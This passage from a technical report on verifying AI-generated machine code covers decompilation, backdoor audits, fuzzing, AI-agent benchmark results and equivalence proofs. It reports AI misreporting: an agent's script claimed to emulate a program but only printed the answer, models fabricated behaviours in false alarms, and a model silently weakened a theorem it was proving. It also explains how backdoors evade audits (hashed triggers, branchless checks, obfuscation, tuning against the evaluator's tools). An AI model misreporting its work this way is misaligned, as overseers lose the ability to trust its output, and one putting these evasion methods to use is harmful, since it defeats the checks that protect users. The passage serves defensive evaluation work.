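At a success rate of 83.9% per function, a program with 20 functions would have about a 3% chance of being recovered entirely correctly if errors occurred independently. Automatic tools can't make up for these errors. Shypula and colleagues selected small programs with known flaws that a standard source-code scanner had identified correctly, compiled them, and ran the same scanner on the code that Decaf and Ghidra recovered. It found 17.6% of the flaws in Decaf's code and 0.8% in Ghidra's.

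### When to accept recovered code

An evaluator should test recovered code against the executable rather than judge it by how convincing it looks. The best test is to recompile the code and compare its bytes with the original, a method called matching decompilation. Video-game enthusiasts have long used it to reconstruct the lost source code of classic games. It requires the same compiler and settings as the original build, which tools can often identify from patterns in the executable. When Shypula and colleagues used Clang on functions originally compiled with GCC, they found no matches.

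If the bytes match, the recovered code is a possible source for that function, and the evaluator can review it almost as if the producer had supplied it. There are still some gaps to close:

- **Addresses.** Both *SoK* and Decaf ignore the bytes that hold addresses, because the linker fills those in later. Two functions that differ only in which other function they call can therefore match. The evaluator should check where each address leads, or link everything and compare the complete files.
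- **Names and comments.** A match can't confirm these. A function that sends data to a stranger compiles to the same instructions if its name is `save_backup`.
- **The compiler.** An infected compiler may put the same backdoor into both versions, so clean-looking source would still match. The evaluator needs a compiler that has passed a test such as diverse double-compiling.
- **Missing code.** A match for every recovered function doesn't cover code that the disassembler never found. The evaluator should account for all the bytes that the processor could run, and find out what any leftovers are.

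When the bytes don't match, the recovered code may still be equivalent, and a tool may be able to prove that. Otherwise the evaluator can run both versions on the same inputs. This would have exposed the factoring error as soon as someone tried 10. But if the model left a backdoor out of the recovered code, the two versions will differ only on inputs that trigger it, so passing tests is good evidence only about a function's ordinary behaviour.

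Recovered code that has passed none of these checks can still help a person or an AI agent decide where to look for a backdoor, and anything suspicious in it is worth investigating in the machine code. But an evaluator should not clear an executable because its unchecked recovered source looks harmless.

A large program will usually have some functions in each group. The evaluator can read the matched functions as source and do the slow work of reading machine code only for the rest.

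### Code that no compiler produced

All 45,000 samples in *SoK* were compiled, as were the programs in the lifting studies above that give coverage figures. A model that emits machine code directly doesn't have to follow compiler conventions, which decompilers rely on at almost every step. For example, decompilers rely on functions passing arguments in the usual registers and returning to their caller, and they recognise jump tables by the way compilers build them. The proofs by Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran assume code compiled from valid C, and Dasgupta and colleagues exclude deliberately obscure code. Language models that decompile code have also learned from compiled examples, and even a change of compiler can hurt their performance. When Decaf judged its candidates from Clang's output instead of GCC's, its success rate on optimised functions without names fell from 83.9% to about 70%.

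Matching decompilation may also be impossible. The first instruction of `may_withdraw`, `xor eax, eax`, has two valid encodings, `31 c0` and `33 c0`. Clang normally uses the first. If a model had written `33 c0`, the function would behave identically, but recompiling its source with Clang would not reproduce the bytes. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing instructions instead of bytes. Matching is harder if the model has chosen instructions, or an arrangement of them, that no compiler would produce from any source, as GPT-6 Astra did in its GPU code. The evaluator then needs an equivalence proof.

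Nobody appears to have measured how much harder such code is to recover. It could be easier in some cases, since a model can write simple, regular machine code if the prompt asks for it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by having a model write machine code for the same 500 functions, confirming that it passes the same tests, and running the same decompilers on it. Until someone does, an evaluator should treat the success rates in this section as applying only to compiled code.

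## Searching the executable for hidden behaviour

Few evaluators can read all the code in a large executable, so an audit has to narrow the search. The audit starts by listing what the program can reach and ends with someone closely reading a small amount of code. AI agents can now do much of this work.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe BinaryAudit, a good test of such audits, in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and asked AI agents to find the function containing the backdoor. Two of the programs are useful examples here: lighttpd, a web server, and dnsmasq, which gives devices their network addresses.

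### Imports and permissions

Most programs rely on shared libraries to start other programs, open files or use the network, and the executable lists the functions it imports from them. The auditor collects these lists for the program and every library that comes with it, then compares them with the effects that the specification permits. If a program that should only turn invoices into a report imports network functions, those imports need an explanation. The auditor also checks which permissions the program requests, and whether any part of its memory is both writable and executable, because the program could put new code there after the audit.

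In the lighttpd test, the planted backdoor ran any command that arrived in a web request header called `X-Forwarded-Debug`. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the imports and noticed that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands. It found the function that called `popen`, decompiled it, and confirmed that the main program used it. This took less than five minutes, though it helped that the function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, had survived compilation.

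An import list can be incomplete, because a program can look up a function by name while it runs or ask the operating system for a service directly without importing anything. The list also can't show whether a program misuses something it is allowed to use, as a web server might misuse the network. The backdoor that approves any withdrawal for one secret account needs no imports, so the list wouldn't reveal it.

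### From untrusted input to a dangerous call

The auditor next traces data through the program. They can follow an outsider's data, such as a network packet or a file, from where it enters to calls that run commands, write files or send data. They can also work backwards from each dangerous call to find out who controls its arguments.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, missed a backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues had added to dnsmasq. The backdoor was seven lines of code that checked each incoming packet for an invented option, number 224, and ran its contents as a shell command. The agent found the text `/bin/sh`, traced it to the right function and saw the call, but dismissed it as "typical of dnsmasq's DHCP lease script execution" and never came back to it. The explanation was plausible, because dnsmasq can run scripts when it hands out addresses. But the agent hadn't checked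 where the command came from, which would have led it to the packet. An audit should therefore record the origin of every argument to every dangerous call, even when the call looks innocent.

Tracing is hardest when a program computes the destination of a call as it runs. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) describe SLYP, a tool they built for AI agents. It works out many of these destinations and writes them into the decompiled code. They tried it on 20 Windows components with 379 functions that other programs can call. In 64 of these functions, two simultaneous calls could make the component use memory it had already released.

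SLYP found all 64 known flaws, with two false alarms when it used GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and four with Opus 4.6, counting the best of three runs on each component. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6 with only basic navigation tools, found 49 and raised 17 false alarms. A conventional analyser built for this kind of flaw found at most 35. The 64 are those that the agents found or outside researchers had reported, so the count omits any that everyone missed. In total, SLYP has uncovered 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, 23 of which have entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

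These were accidental flaws of a known type, and the agents knew what to look for. Hidden behaviour has no fixed pattern, so an auditor can't expect the same success in finding it.

### Fuzzing with coverage feedback

A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. With coverage feedback, it records which blocks of code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new blocks, and changes them further. Without source code, the fuzzer can record coverage by running the program in an emulator or inserting counters into the machine code.

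Suppose a backdoor checks for a four-byte secret. Random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program compares one byte at a time, each correct byte makes it run a new block of code, and the fuzzer keeps that input. The fuzzer then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, as long as it changes the right byte. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, and the fuzzer again needs about 4.3 billion tries. Some fuzzers avoid this by copying the constant from the comparison into the next input. An attacker can prevent that by storing only a hash of the secret.

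Fuzzers normally look for crashes, which a working backdoor doesn't cause, so the auditor needs a monitor that reports every action outside the specification's closed list. For example, dnsmasq should never start a shell on a test machine with no scripts set up. An option number in a packet has only 256 possible values, so a fuzzer would soon try 224, and the monitor would probably have caught the backdoor that Opus 4.6 dismissed.

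### Comparing programs and reading what never ran

The auditor can also run the fuzzer's saved inputs through a trusted program that does the same job, then compare the two programs' output and requests to the operating system. If there is a trusted earlier version, the auditor can compare it with the new one function by function and read only the changes.

A newly generated program may have no earlier version to compare it with, and comparing executables can be difficult. In some BinaryAudit tasks, the agents received three executables and had to say which ones contained backdoors. Grabowski and colleagues had expected this to be easier than finding the exact function containing a backdoor, but it wasn't. An attacker can also hide a malicious change among harmless ones. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes a test program whose developers altered a slightly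 old copy of an encryption library and labelled it as the latest version. Anyone comparing it with the real latest version would find many harmless differences.

Fuzzing also produces a list of the code blocks that no input reached. If a backdoor has its own code and nothing triggered it, that code is on the list. The auditor reads these blocks, beginning with any that lead to dangerous calls, and works out what would make each one run. This is the best step for finding secret triggers that tests miss, but the list can be very long in a large program, and most of it will be routine error handling.

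A backdoor doesn't always need its own code, however. Consider this version of `may_withdraw`:

```c
return (amount <= 500) | (account == 7201394417);
```

A compiler can translate a check for a hidden trigger without using a jump, so every instruction runs on every call and one ordinary test gives complete coverage. The hidden code may also be encrypted until the trigger occurs, in which case a coverage tool treats it as data. The auditor should therefore read the functions that make important decisions, even if the fuzzer has covered them fully, and account for any large block of unexplained data.

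### How many planted backdoors AI agents find

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models on BinaryAudit's 33 tasks, some of which test tool use or contain no backdoor. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, did best and found 49% of the planted backdoors. Gemini reported backdoors in 17% of its runs on clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025 and run at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. The average false-alarm rate across models was 28%. Grabowski and colleagues had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

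Models differ in which backdoors they miss. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*, GPT-5.2-Codex found five different dnsmasq backdoors in every run, including one that called the operating system directly. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.4 found only 18% of backdoors at its highest setting. The BinaryAudit ranking contains no model released after spring 2026.

In some false alarms, the model made up the behaviour it reported. One server checks that the value of its `max-cache-ttl` setting is a number and never runs it, but Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported that the server ran the value as a shell command. Starting the server with a command in that setting would have disproved the report in seconds.

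The auditor should therefore ask for a demonstration of every alarm, such as a packet that makes dnsmasq run a harmless command. SLYP has the agent write a program that attacks the suspected flaw, and a debugger confirms the crash. With Opus 4.6 this worked in 27 of 40 cases. Without SLYP's tools, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex confirmed any. A failed demonstration is weak evidence that an alarm is false, because the other 13 cases were also real flaws.

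### Larger and less familiar programs

BinaryAudit uses well-known programs whose source code the models have probably seen in training, whereas a newly generated executable may not resemble anything public. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that unfamiliar programs can be much harder for a model to analyse. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, worked out the file format of a slightly altered version of the compression program gzip for about $2. Doing the same for a newly written compressor cost about $31 per attempt, and the model fully solved seven of its eight builds.

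The benchmark SRE-Bench first appeared in August 2026. It consists of 19 unpublished programs, which took experts more than 5,000 hours to write and average about 17,000 lines. Its developers compiled them in different ways, with and without protection against analysis, to get 262 executables with six tasks each. An automatic grader checks every answer.

Results on tiny programs are a poor guide to performance at this size. In *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated programs, all under 60 lines, within five minutes each. On SRE-Bench, the same model completed all six tasks for 3.8% of the executables.

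GPT-5.6 Sol managed this for 31.5% of the executables for which it gave gradable results, and Claude Fable 5.1, in use by September 2026, for 26.9%. Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra, also in use by September, fully solved 82.3% of the executables it completed. However, it often refused on security grounds and gave gradable results for only 181 of the 262. In internal tests without safeguards or spending limits, it fully solved 88.0% of executables per attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%.

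The games in SRE-Bench are the closest match to a search for hidden behaviour. Each contains six secret behaviours that never occur in normal play, and the agent must work out how to trigger them. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) published results on 1 September in which GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 3.5 of the six and never all six. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra found all six in about 68% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 54%, though both figures were only about 35% for the game written in Rust. The public version of GPT-6 Astra gave no gradable result for any of the games, so an evaluator may need special access from the provider to use the best models for this work.

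Unlike a real auditor, these agents knew that hidden behaviour existed. SRE-Bench also has no clean games, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from security competitions to see where agents get stuck. On hard puzzles, the agents usually mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what the code did, and more time or money led to a solution in few of those runs.

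### Agents and human experts

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents with 48 people who had analysed the same two small programs in an earlier study. Both programs had security weaknesses, and a seven-point scale measured how well each analyst understood them. The table compares the ten best people on each program with the three best models, all from 2026.

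| Analyst | Score on program 1 | Score on program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The models took about eleven minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

People kept returning to functions they had already read. The best agents collected code from all over the program and rarely looked at anything twice, which Doria and colleagues call "greedy fetching". This worked on small programs, where the agent could keep all the code in view. But in a survey of 4,000 real executables, 2% to 39%, depending on the type of program, had decompiled code too long for a model that can take in a million tokens. An agent that rarely rereads code is also unlikely to correct an early mistake, like the one Opus 4.6 made with dnsmasq. One remedy is to have a second agent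 trace each dismissed call again without seeing the first agent's explanation.

### Programs built to resist analysis

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs obfuscated a small password checker in different ways and asked Opus 4.6 to recover the password by reading the code, without running it. The model solved 8 of the 20 versions, but none of the seven with the most layers of obfuscation. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average, and failed ones cost $4.83.

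The developers then spent a few days making their own protections with AI help, testing each version on Opus 4.6 and improving it until the model failed. One hid the password checker under 100,000 layers of encryption. The program unpacked itself in about 55 milliseconds, but the model couldn't run it and used up its $10 budget. An auditor who can run the program in an isolated machine and save the unpacked code should have less trouble.

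Another version was disguised as an ordinary encryption tool and ran its hidden code only if the user chose algorithm number −1. Opus 4.6 described the tool and reported nothing suspicious. Even when told that something was hidden, the model scored one out of five. The developers thought a skilled person would find the code within five minutes.

Quarkslab, a security company, let agents run code as well as read it. Its agents, using Opus 4.6 and later Opus 5, extracted and ran the code that decoded the hidden text, but never undid a protection. They reported right and wrong answers with equal confidence, and one script that supposedly emulated the program only printed the answer. They also described Quarkslab's harmless protection code as typical of malware. An auditor should check the log of an agent's commands to see whether it did the work it reports. Names and other text inside an executable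 can also mislead an AI analyst, so the auditor should treat them as unverified statements by the producer.

These results may already be out of date for the strongest models. The protections in SRE-Bench cut Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10, although each task it solved cost about one and a half times as much.

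Malware analysts have to study programs even when the code is hidden, but someone deciding whether a program may run can refuse one that hides its code or ask the producer for an unprotected version.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose an organisation audits a million programs and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. An auditor with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results would find 490 of the 1,000 bad programs and raise 169,830 false alarms on the 999,000 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

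490 ÷ (490 + 169,830) ≈ 0.3%.

Someone would have to investigate about 350 alarms to find one backdoor. The next table shows how this changes with the error rates.

| Backdoors found | Clean programs flagged | Alarms that are real | Cleared programs that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 17% | 0.3% | 1 in 1,630 |
| 46% | 12% | 0.4% | 1 in 1,630 |
| 46% | 0.001% | 98% | 1 in 1,850 |
| 46% | 0% | 100% | 1 in 1,850 |

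The last row uses GPT-5.2-Codex's results, which include no false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate were zero, every alarm would deserve an immediate investigation, but the evidence for that rate is weak. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/gpt-5.4-high* lists eight BinaryAudit tasks with clean programs, and each model tries every task three times. A model that flags 12% of clean programs would still have about a 5% chance of completing those 24 runs without a false alarm, and the second row shows the effect of a rate that high. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, as in the third row. Confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of clean programs.

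Nearly all of SLYP's alarms were real, partly because flaws were common in the components it examined. With GPT-5.4, it wrongly flagged two of 315 sound functions, or 0.6%. If only one function in 1,000 had been vulnerable, only about one alarm in seven would have been real at the same error rates.

A clean result changes the chance of a backdoor much less. In every row of the table, that chance is still more than half of what it was before the audit. An audit that found 90% of backdoors and raised no false alarms would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

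Repeating the audit helps less than expected, because a model that fails on a program once is likely to fail on it again. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra failed on 12% of its attempts at SRE-Bench. If the failures were independent, it would fail four times in a row on about one executable in 4,800, but it did so on two of the 262. Combining methods such as reading and monitored fuzzing works better, since they miss different things.

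All these figures apply only if the backdoors resemble the ones in the tests. A malicious producer can run the evaluator's own tools on each version and release only one that passes, as Elastic's developers did. The detection rate for that program could then be close to zero, and a clean result would give the evaluator almost no information. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some of their tests private. They can also plant harmless backdoors of several kinds in copies of the program and count how many the audit finds.

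An auditor may be able to trace every dangerous call in a small program and read every block, and a clean result is then strong evidence that the program has no hidden behaviour. If the executable is large and comes from an untrusted producer, a clean result mainly shows that it has no obvious backdoor, which is not enough to justify giving it access to anything valuable.

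## Proving that the executable matches a reference program

Unlike an audit, a proof can rule out unwanted behaviour on every input. One way to do this is to prove that the executable matches a reference program, which does the same job and is simple enough for people to read. The reference can be slow because only the executable has to run in production. People review the reference, and the proof shows that what they learn about its behaviour also holds for the executable.

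The executable can be produced independently of the reference. A bank could ask a programmer for a simple ten-line sorting routine, then accept any executable that provably gives the same results, whether a compiler, a model or a person produced it. The reference can also be an older version of the program or recovered code that somebody has reviewed.

Programmers who can't read formal logic can still read a reference program and run it on examples. The reference also covers things that the writer of a specification might forget. If the reference never uses the network, an executable that matches it can't either, provided the proof counts network traffic as behaviour. But the executable will also share the reference's mistakes, such as approving a withdrawal of −100.

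### Equivalence and refinement

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives precise definitions of what it means for two programs to match. Write P ⇓ B if program P can run with observable behaviour B. This behaviour includes the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, for example by dividing by zero. For a reference R and an executable E:

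- **Equivalence:** for every B, E ⇓ B if and only if R ⇓ B.
- **Refinement:** for every B, if E ⇓ B, then R ⇓ B.

An evaluator usually needs to prove refinement rather than equivalence. Suppose the reference sorts invoices by date and allows any order for invoices with the same date. An executable that always puts the larger of two such invoices first refines the reference but is not equivalent to it, because it never produces the other permitted order.

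The reverse of refinement, "if R ⇓ B, then E ⇓ B", is often easier to prove, but it allows the executable to have extra behaviours. Leroy proves this direction, then rules out extra behaviours by proving that the machine code is deterministic.

In practice, compiler researchers require refinement only where the reference doesn't go wrong. Otherwise a compiler couldn't delete an unused division, since the original program might have crashed on it. This exception is dangerous if the producer may be malicious. In C, signed overflow counts as going wrong, so a reference that computes `amount * 8` with 32-bit signed integers goes wrong for any amount from 268,435,456 upwards. An executable could open a network connection for those amounts and still pass. The evaluator should therefore prove that the reference never goes wrong, or have it written in a language that defines the result of every operation.

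A refinement proof also covers only what counts as observable behaviour, which usually excludes exact timing.

### How a solver finds a counterexample

Suppose the reference multiplies a signed 32-bit number by 8, with results that wrap around on overflow, and the executable shifts the bits left by three places. These always agree. It is tempting to assume that dividing by 8 and shifting right by three places also agree. To check, a tool asks a solver for a number on which they differ:

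```smt2
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (distinct (bvsdiv x #x00000008)     ; x divided by 8
                  (bvashr x #x00000003)))   ; x shifted right by 3
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns `sat`, meaning that such a number exists, along with an example such as `#xffffffff`, which is −1. Dividing −1 by 8 gives −0.125, and the processor drops the fraction to get 0. In binary, −1 is 32 ones, and a signed right shift fills the empty places on the left with copies of the first bit, so the result is still −1. For multiplication and the left shift, the solver returns `unsat`, meaning that no counterexample exists and the two give the same result for all 4.3 billion inputs.

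The solver typically represents a 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false variables and each operation as a logical circuit. It tries values for some variables, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It records the cause of each contradiction so it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

This example is small enough to work out by hand. For positive numbers, division and the shift both round down. For negative numbers, division rounds up, which has the same effect as adding 7 before the shift. Adding 7 changes the result only if at least one of the last three bits is 1. A counterexample therefore needs a 1 in the first bit and a 1 somewhere in the last three. Compilers add 7 to negative numbers before they shift, and with that correction the solver returns `unsat`.

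Solvers can also find some secret triggers that testing would almost certainly miss. For example, a solver can compare the version of `may_withdraw` that approves any amount for account 7201394417 with a reference that only checks the limit. The two differ only when the amount is above 500 and the account number is 7201394417. The solver can get that number directly from the code, whereas trying every account number would take 585 years.

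An attacker could store only a hash of the account number. The solver would then have to find a number with that hash and would probably run out of time. But it couldn't prove the programs match either, so an evaluator who requires a proof would still reject the executable.

### Verified compilers

A verified compiler comes with a single proof that covers every program it compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C. By 2009, Leroy's team had worked on it for four years. They wrote most of the compiler in the language of the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and proved that each step from C to assembly preserves the program's behaviour. CompCert first produced code for PowerPC processors, which are common in aircraft, and later versions also support others, including PC and ARM processors.

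CompCert's proof made a practical difference. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. Five were in CompCert, all in a part that the proof did not cover at the time. Despite considerable effort, the testers found no fault in how CompCert generated code. But the proof stops at assembly, so it doesn't cover the assembler and linker that produce the final file. CompCert also optimises less than GCC, so the programs it compiles usually run more slowly.

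CakeML, in development since the early 2010s, compiles a dialect of the programming language ML. Its proof covers every step from the program's text to machine code. The developers also compiled the compiler inside a proof assistant, so the proof covers the compiler's own executable. CakeML's main limitation for an evaluator is that few programs are written in its language. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) note that verified compilers take a lot of work and that each proof applies to only one source language and toolchain.

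Neither compiler helps with machine code that a model wrote directly. Leroy's definition of a verified compiler has this form:

for all S and C: if Comp(S) = C, then C matches S.

Here, S is a source program and Comp(S) is the compiler's output for it. If the code came from somewhere else, the condition after "if" is false and the theorem doesn't apply, even when the model started from the same source and its code is correct.

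An evaluator can still compile the reference program with a verified compiler and run the result. If that is fast enough, the evaluator doesn't need to run the opaque executable.

### Checking one translation at a time

Translation validation checks a particular output after it is produced. A validator accepts the new code only if it can prove that the code matches the reference, regardless of who or what wrote it. Because of Rice's theorem, a validator has to reject some correct programs.

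Leroy shows that an untrusted compiler gives the same guarantee as a verified one if a verified validator checks each output. By the same reasoning, an organisation can have a model write a faster version of the reference program and run it if the validator accepts it. If the validator rejects it, the organisation can run an ordinary compiled copy of the reference and lose only the speedup.

Alive2 is the leading validator for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. It compares a function's intermediate representation before and after an optimisation. The developers of LLVM use it widely to check new optimisations before accepting them. It needs no human proof work, and for simple changes it takes less than a second. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, describe three weaknesses:

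- It can run out of time on long functions or difficult arithmetic.
- It checks an optimisation for one size of number at a time, such as 32 bits.
- It checks only a fixed number of passes through each loop.

Alive2 also doesn't read machine code. To use it on an executable, the evaluator has to lift the executable into LLVM's intermediate representation, translate the reference into the same form, and trust both translations. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) uses a language model to translate programs from one kind of processor to another by writing assembly directly. It notes that validators such as Alive2 mainly handle the intermediate representation rather than assembly.

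### The seL4 binary proof

In 2013, Sewell and colleagues applied translation validation to the machine code of a real operating-system kernel, seL4. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. Researchers had already written more than 200,000 lines of proof that seL4's C code met its specification. Sewell and colleagues wanted to extend that result to the 11,736 instructions that GCC, an ordinary compiler, had produced from it.

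The seL4 researchers did not use CompCert because its proof uses a different proof assistant and a slightly different interpretation of C, which made it hard to combine with the existing seL4 proofs. Spinale adds in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025) that the code CompCert generates would have been slower.

The method has three steps:

1. Translate the C code into a simple graph language that has only assignments, branches and function calls.
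2. Lift the machine code into the same language. For each function, the lifter also produces a proof that its result agrees with a formal description of the ARM processor.
3. Compare the functions in pairs. The tool assumes that both versions receive the same inputs and memory, adds the claim that some output differs, and asks a solver whether this is possible. If it isn't, the machine code refines the C code.

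When one function calls another, the tool assumes that the called function matches its counterpart in the reference program and checks that pair separately. This splits one very large problem into a few hundred smaller ones.

The table shows the results at two of GCC's optimisation settings.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
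| Not attempted to the end | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Lifting the machine code took another six to eight hours. Most of the unfinished pairs involved direct access to the hardware, which the earlier proof about the C code had also left out. The kernel ran 15–20% slower at level 1 than at level 2, depending on the operation.

The team found places where GCC and the earlier proof interpreted C differently, but no compiler bugs. It also had to make a few changes to the kernel's source so that the tool could handle it.

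Such a proof needs maintenance. In September 2025, Spinale said that the tool needed updating for changes in seL4 and GCC, and that a rewrite was unfinished. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a binary proof for a second kind of processor, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one of nine configurations, an ARM board. The verified configurations also exclude the code that starts the kernel when the machine boots.

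The next table compares what each proof connects and what an evaluator has to trust.

| System | What the proof connects | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Any C program it compiles and the resulting assembly | Rocq, the definitions of C and assembly, the process that built the compiler, the assembler and linker |
| CakeML | Any CakeML program it compiles and the resulting machine code | The proof assistant, the definitions of the language and processor, the code for input and output |
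| Alive2 | One function before and after an optimisation | Alive2 itself, its model of the intermediate representation, the solver |
| seL4 binary proof | One kernel's C code and its machine code | Two proof assistants, the comparison tool, two solvers, the description of the processor, the program that loads the kernel |

### What AI has changed

Proof assistants can handle cases that solvers can't, but until recently people had to write the proofs. Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to do much of that work. Like Alive2, Trivet checks changes to code in LLVM's intermediate representation.

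An ordinary program first writes the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant. It splits the theorem into cases, proves the routine ones and leaves gaps for the rest, which the model fills. Meanwhile, the model looks for a counterexample, and another program turns any plausible candidate into a proof that the change is wrong. Lean checks every proof. Trivet also rejects a proof that alters the theorem, leaves a gap or adds a new assumption. A mistake by the model can therefore waste time but can't make Trivet accept a wrong change.

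Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 changes, half of them wrong, with a limit of two hours each.

| Type of change | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one size of number | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong, one size of number | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Correct, any size of number | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Wrong, any size of number | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Correct, removes a loop | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
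| Wrong, removes a loop | 14 | 13 | Not tested |

The comparison in the first two rows favours Trivet, because the researchers chose half of those cases for being too hard for Alive2 to finish within its usual ten-second limit. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easy correct changes, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. It therefore makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases Alive2 can't settle.

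One hard case was the claim that (x ÷ y) × y is never more than x, for whole numbers and division that rounds down. This is obvious to a person, but Alive2's solver has to work through the 32-bit division and multiplication bit by bit, and it had not finished after two hours. Trivet proved the claim in under six minutes.

The one case that Trivet couldn't settle involved a subtly wrong change. The original code adds x to a total n times in a loop, and the new code computes x × n instead. The two agree for ordinary numbers but can differ when x is poison, a special LLVM value that marks the result of an invalid operation and spreads to most calculations that use it. If x is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this counterexample in its five attempts, and Trivet correctly left the case open.

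Most of the savings came from the ordinary program that prepares the proof. Without it, the model proved 47 of the 60 correct changes that had no loops. The program cut the average cost of those 47 proofs from $13.23 to $1.47.

AI can also help to build verified compilers. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, February 2026) describes a proof for one step of CertiRocq (called CertiCoq in the paper), a compiler for Rocq's own language. The step names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), then compute f(a)". Experts had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a related step. Using that proof as a template, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,783-line proof for the new step in about 96 hours, with human guidance and a small manual correction near the end.

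The new theorem covers only programs that finish, whereas the experts' proof also covered programs that run forever. The experts' method compares how many steps the original and translated programs take, and it fails here because the translated program can take fewer. When the model ran into this problem, it removed the condition about steps from the theorem without flagging the change. The removal was noticed only when a later proof needed the condition. Rocq had accepted the proof of the weaker theorem, just as verifiers accept specifications that are too weak.

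As proofs get easier to produce, proving each executable separately becomes more practical, as Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou have done for Ethereum contracts. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) applies AI-assisted proofs to programs translated from one language to another, the kind of translation Claude did on Bun.

### Where these methods stop

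Alive2 copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times and checks only those copies. If the limit is eight, it can miss an error that first appears on the ninth pass. A proof by induction covers any number of passes, but someone has to find a relation that stays true throughout. For the loop that adds x to a total n times, the relation is "after i passes, the total is i × x". This is true at the start, when both sides are 0, and each pass adds x to both sides, so the total after n passes is n × x.

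The seL4 tool looks for such relations by trial and error. It succeeded with the first serious candidate for 33 of 43 loops, but one loop took 84 attempts. The tool also needs a point in each pass through the loop where the two programs are in step. An optimising compiler can remove that point, for example by moving a memory write out of the loop. Changes to loops caused most of the 18 failures at level 2. The tool can't handle nested loops. Trivet supports only one simple kind of loop, and only when the new code has no loop.

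A program can reach the same memory through different addresses, so a validator has to work out which writes might affect which reads. This is easier for seL4 because its code never takes the address of a local variable, so the tool can treat the stack, where local variables are stored, separately from other memory. But the tool's rules for recognising the stack depend on patterns in GCC's output, and the team had to adjust them each time it changed GCC version. Machine code written by a model may not follow those patterns. Trivet doesn't yet support memory operations or floating-point numbers.

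**Concurrency.** When two threads of ten instructions each run at once, their instructions can mix in 184,756 orders, and modern processors may also let one thread see another's writes late. The seL4 proof avoids most of this because the kernel runs with interrupts switched off, except at a few points where it checks for them. Heiser (2026) notes that the verification still applies only to a single processor core.

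A 40-megabyte executable is about 850 times as large as the seL4 code that Sewell and colleagues checked, which takes up about 47 kilobytes. Comparing functions in pairs keeps the work manageable only if the functions in the two programs correspond. A model may merge functions, split them or organise the program in a completely different way.

Spinale separates the search for loop relations from the final check, and only the check has to be trustworthy, because a wrong relation makes the proof fail. An evaluator can therefore make the proof easier by asking the producer to keep the reference program's function boundaries in the executable and supply the loop relations, without trusting the producer to get them right.

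## Proving directly that the executable meets its specification

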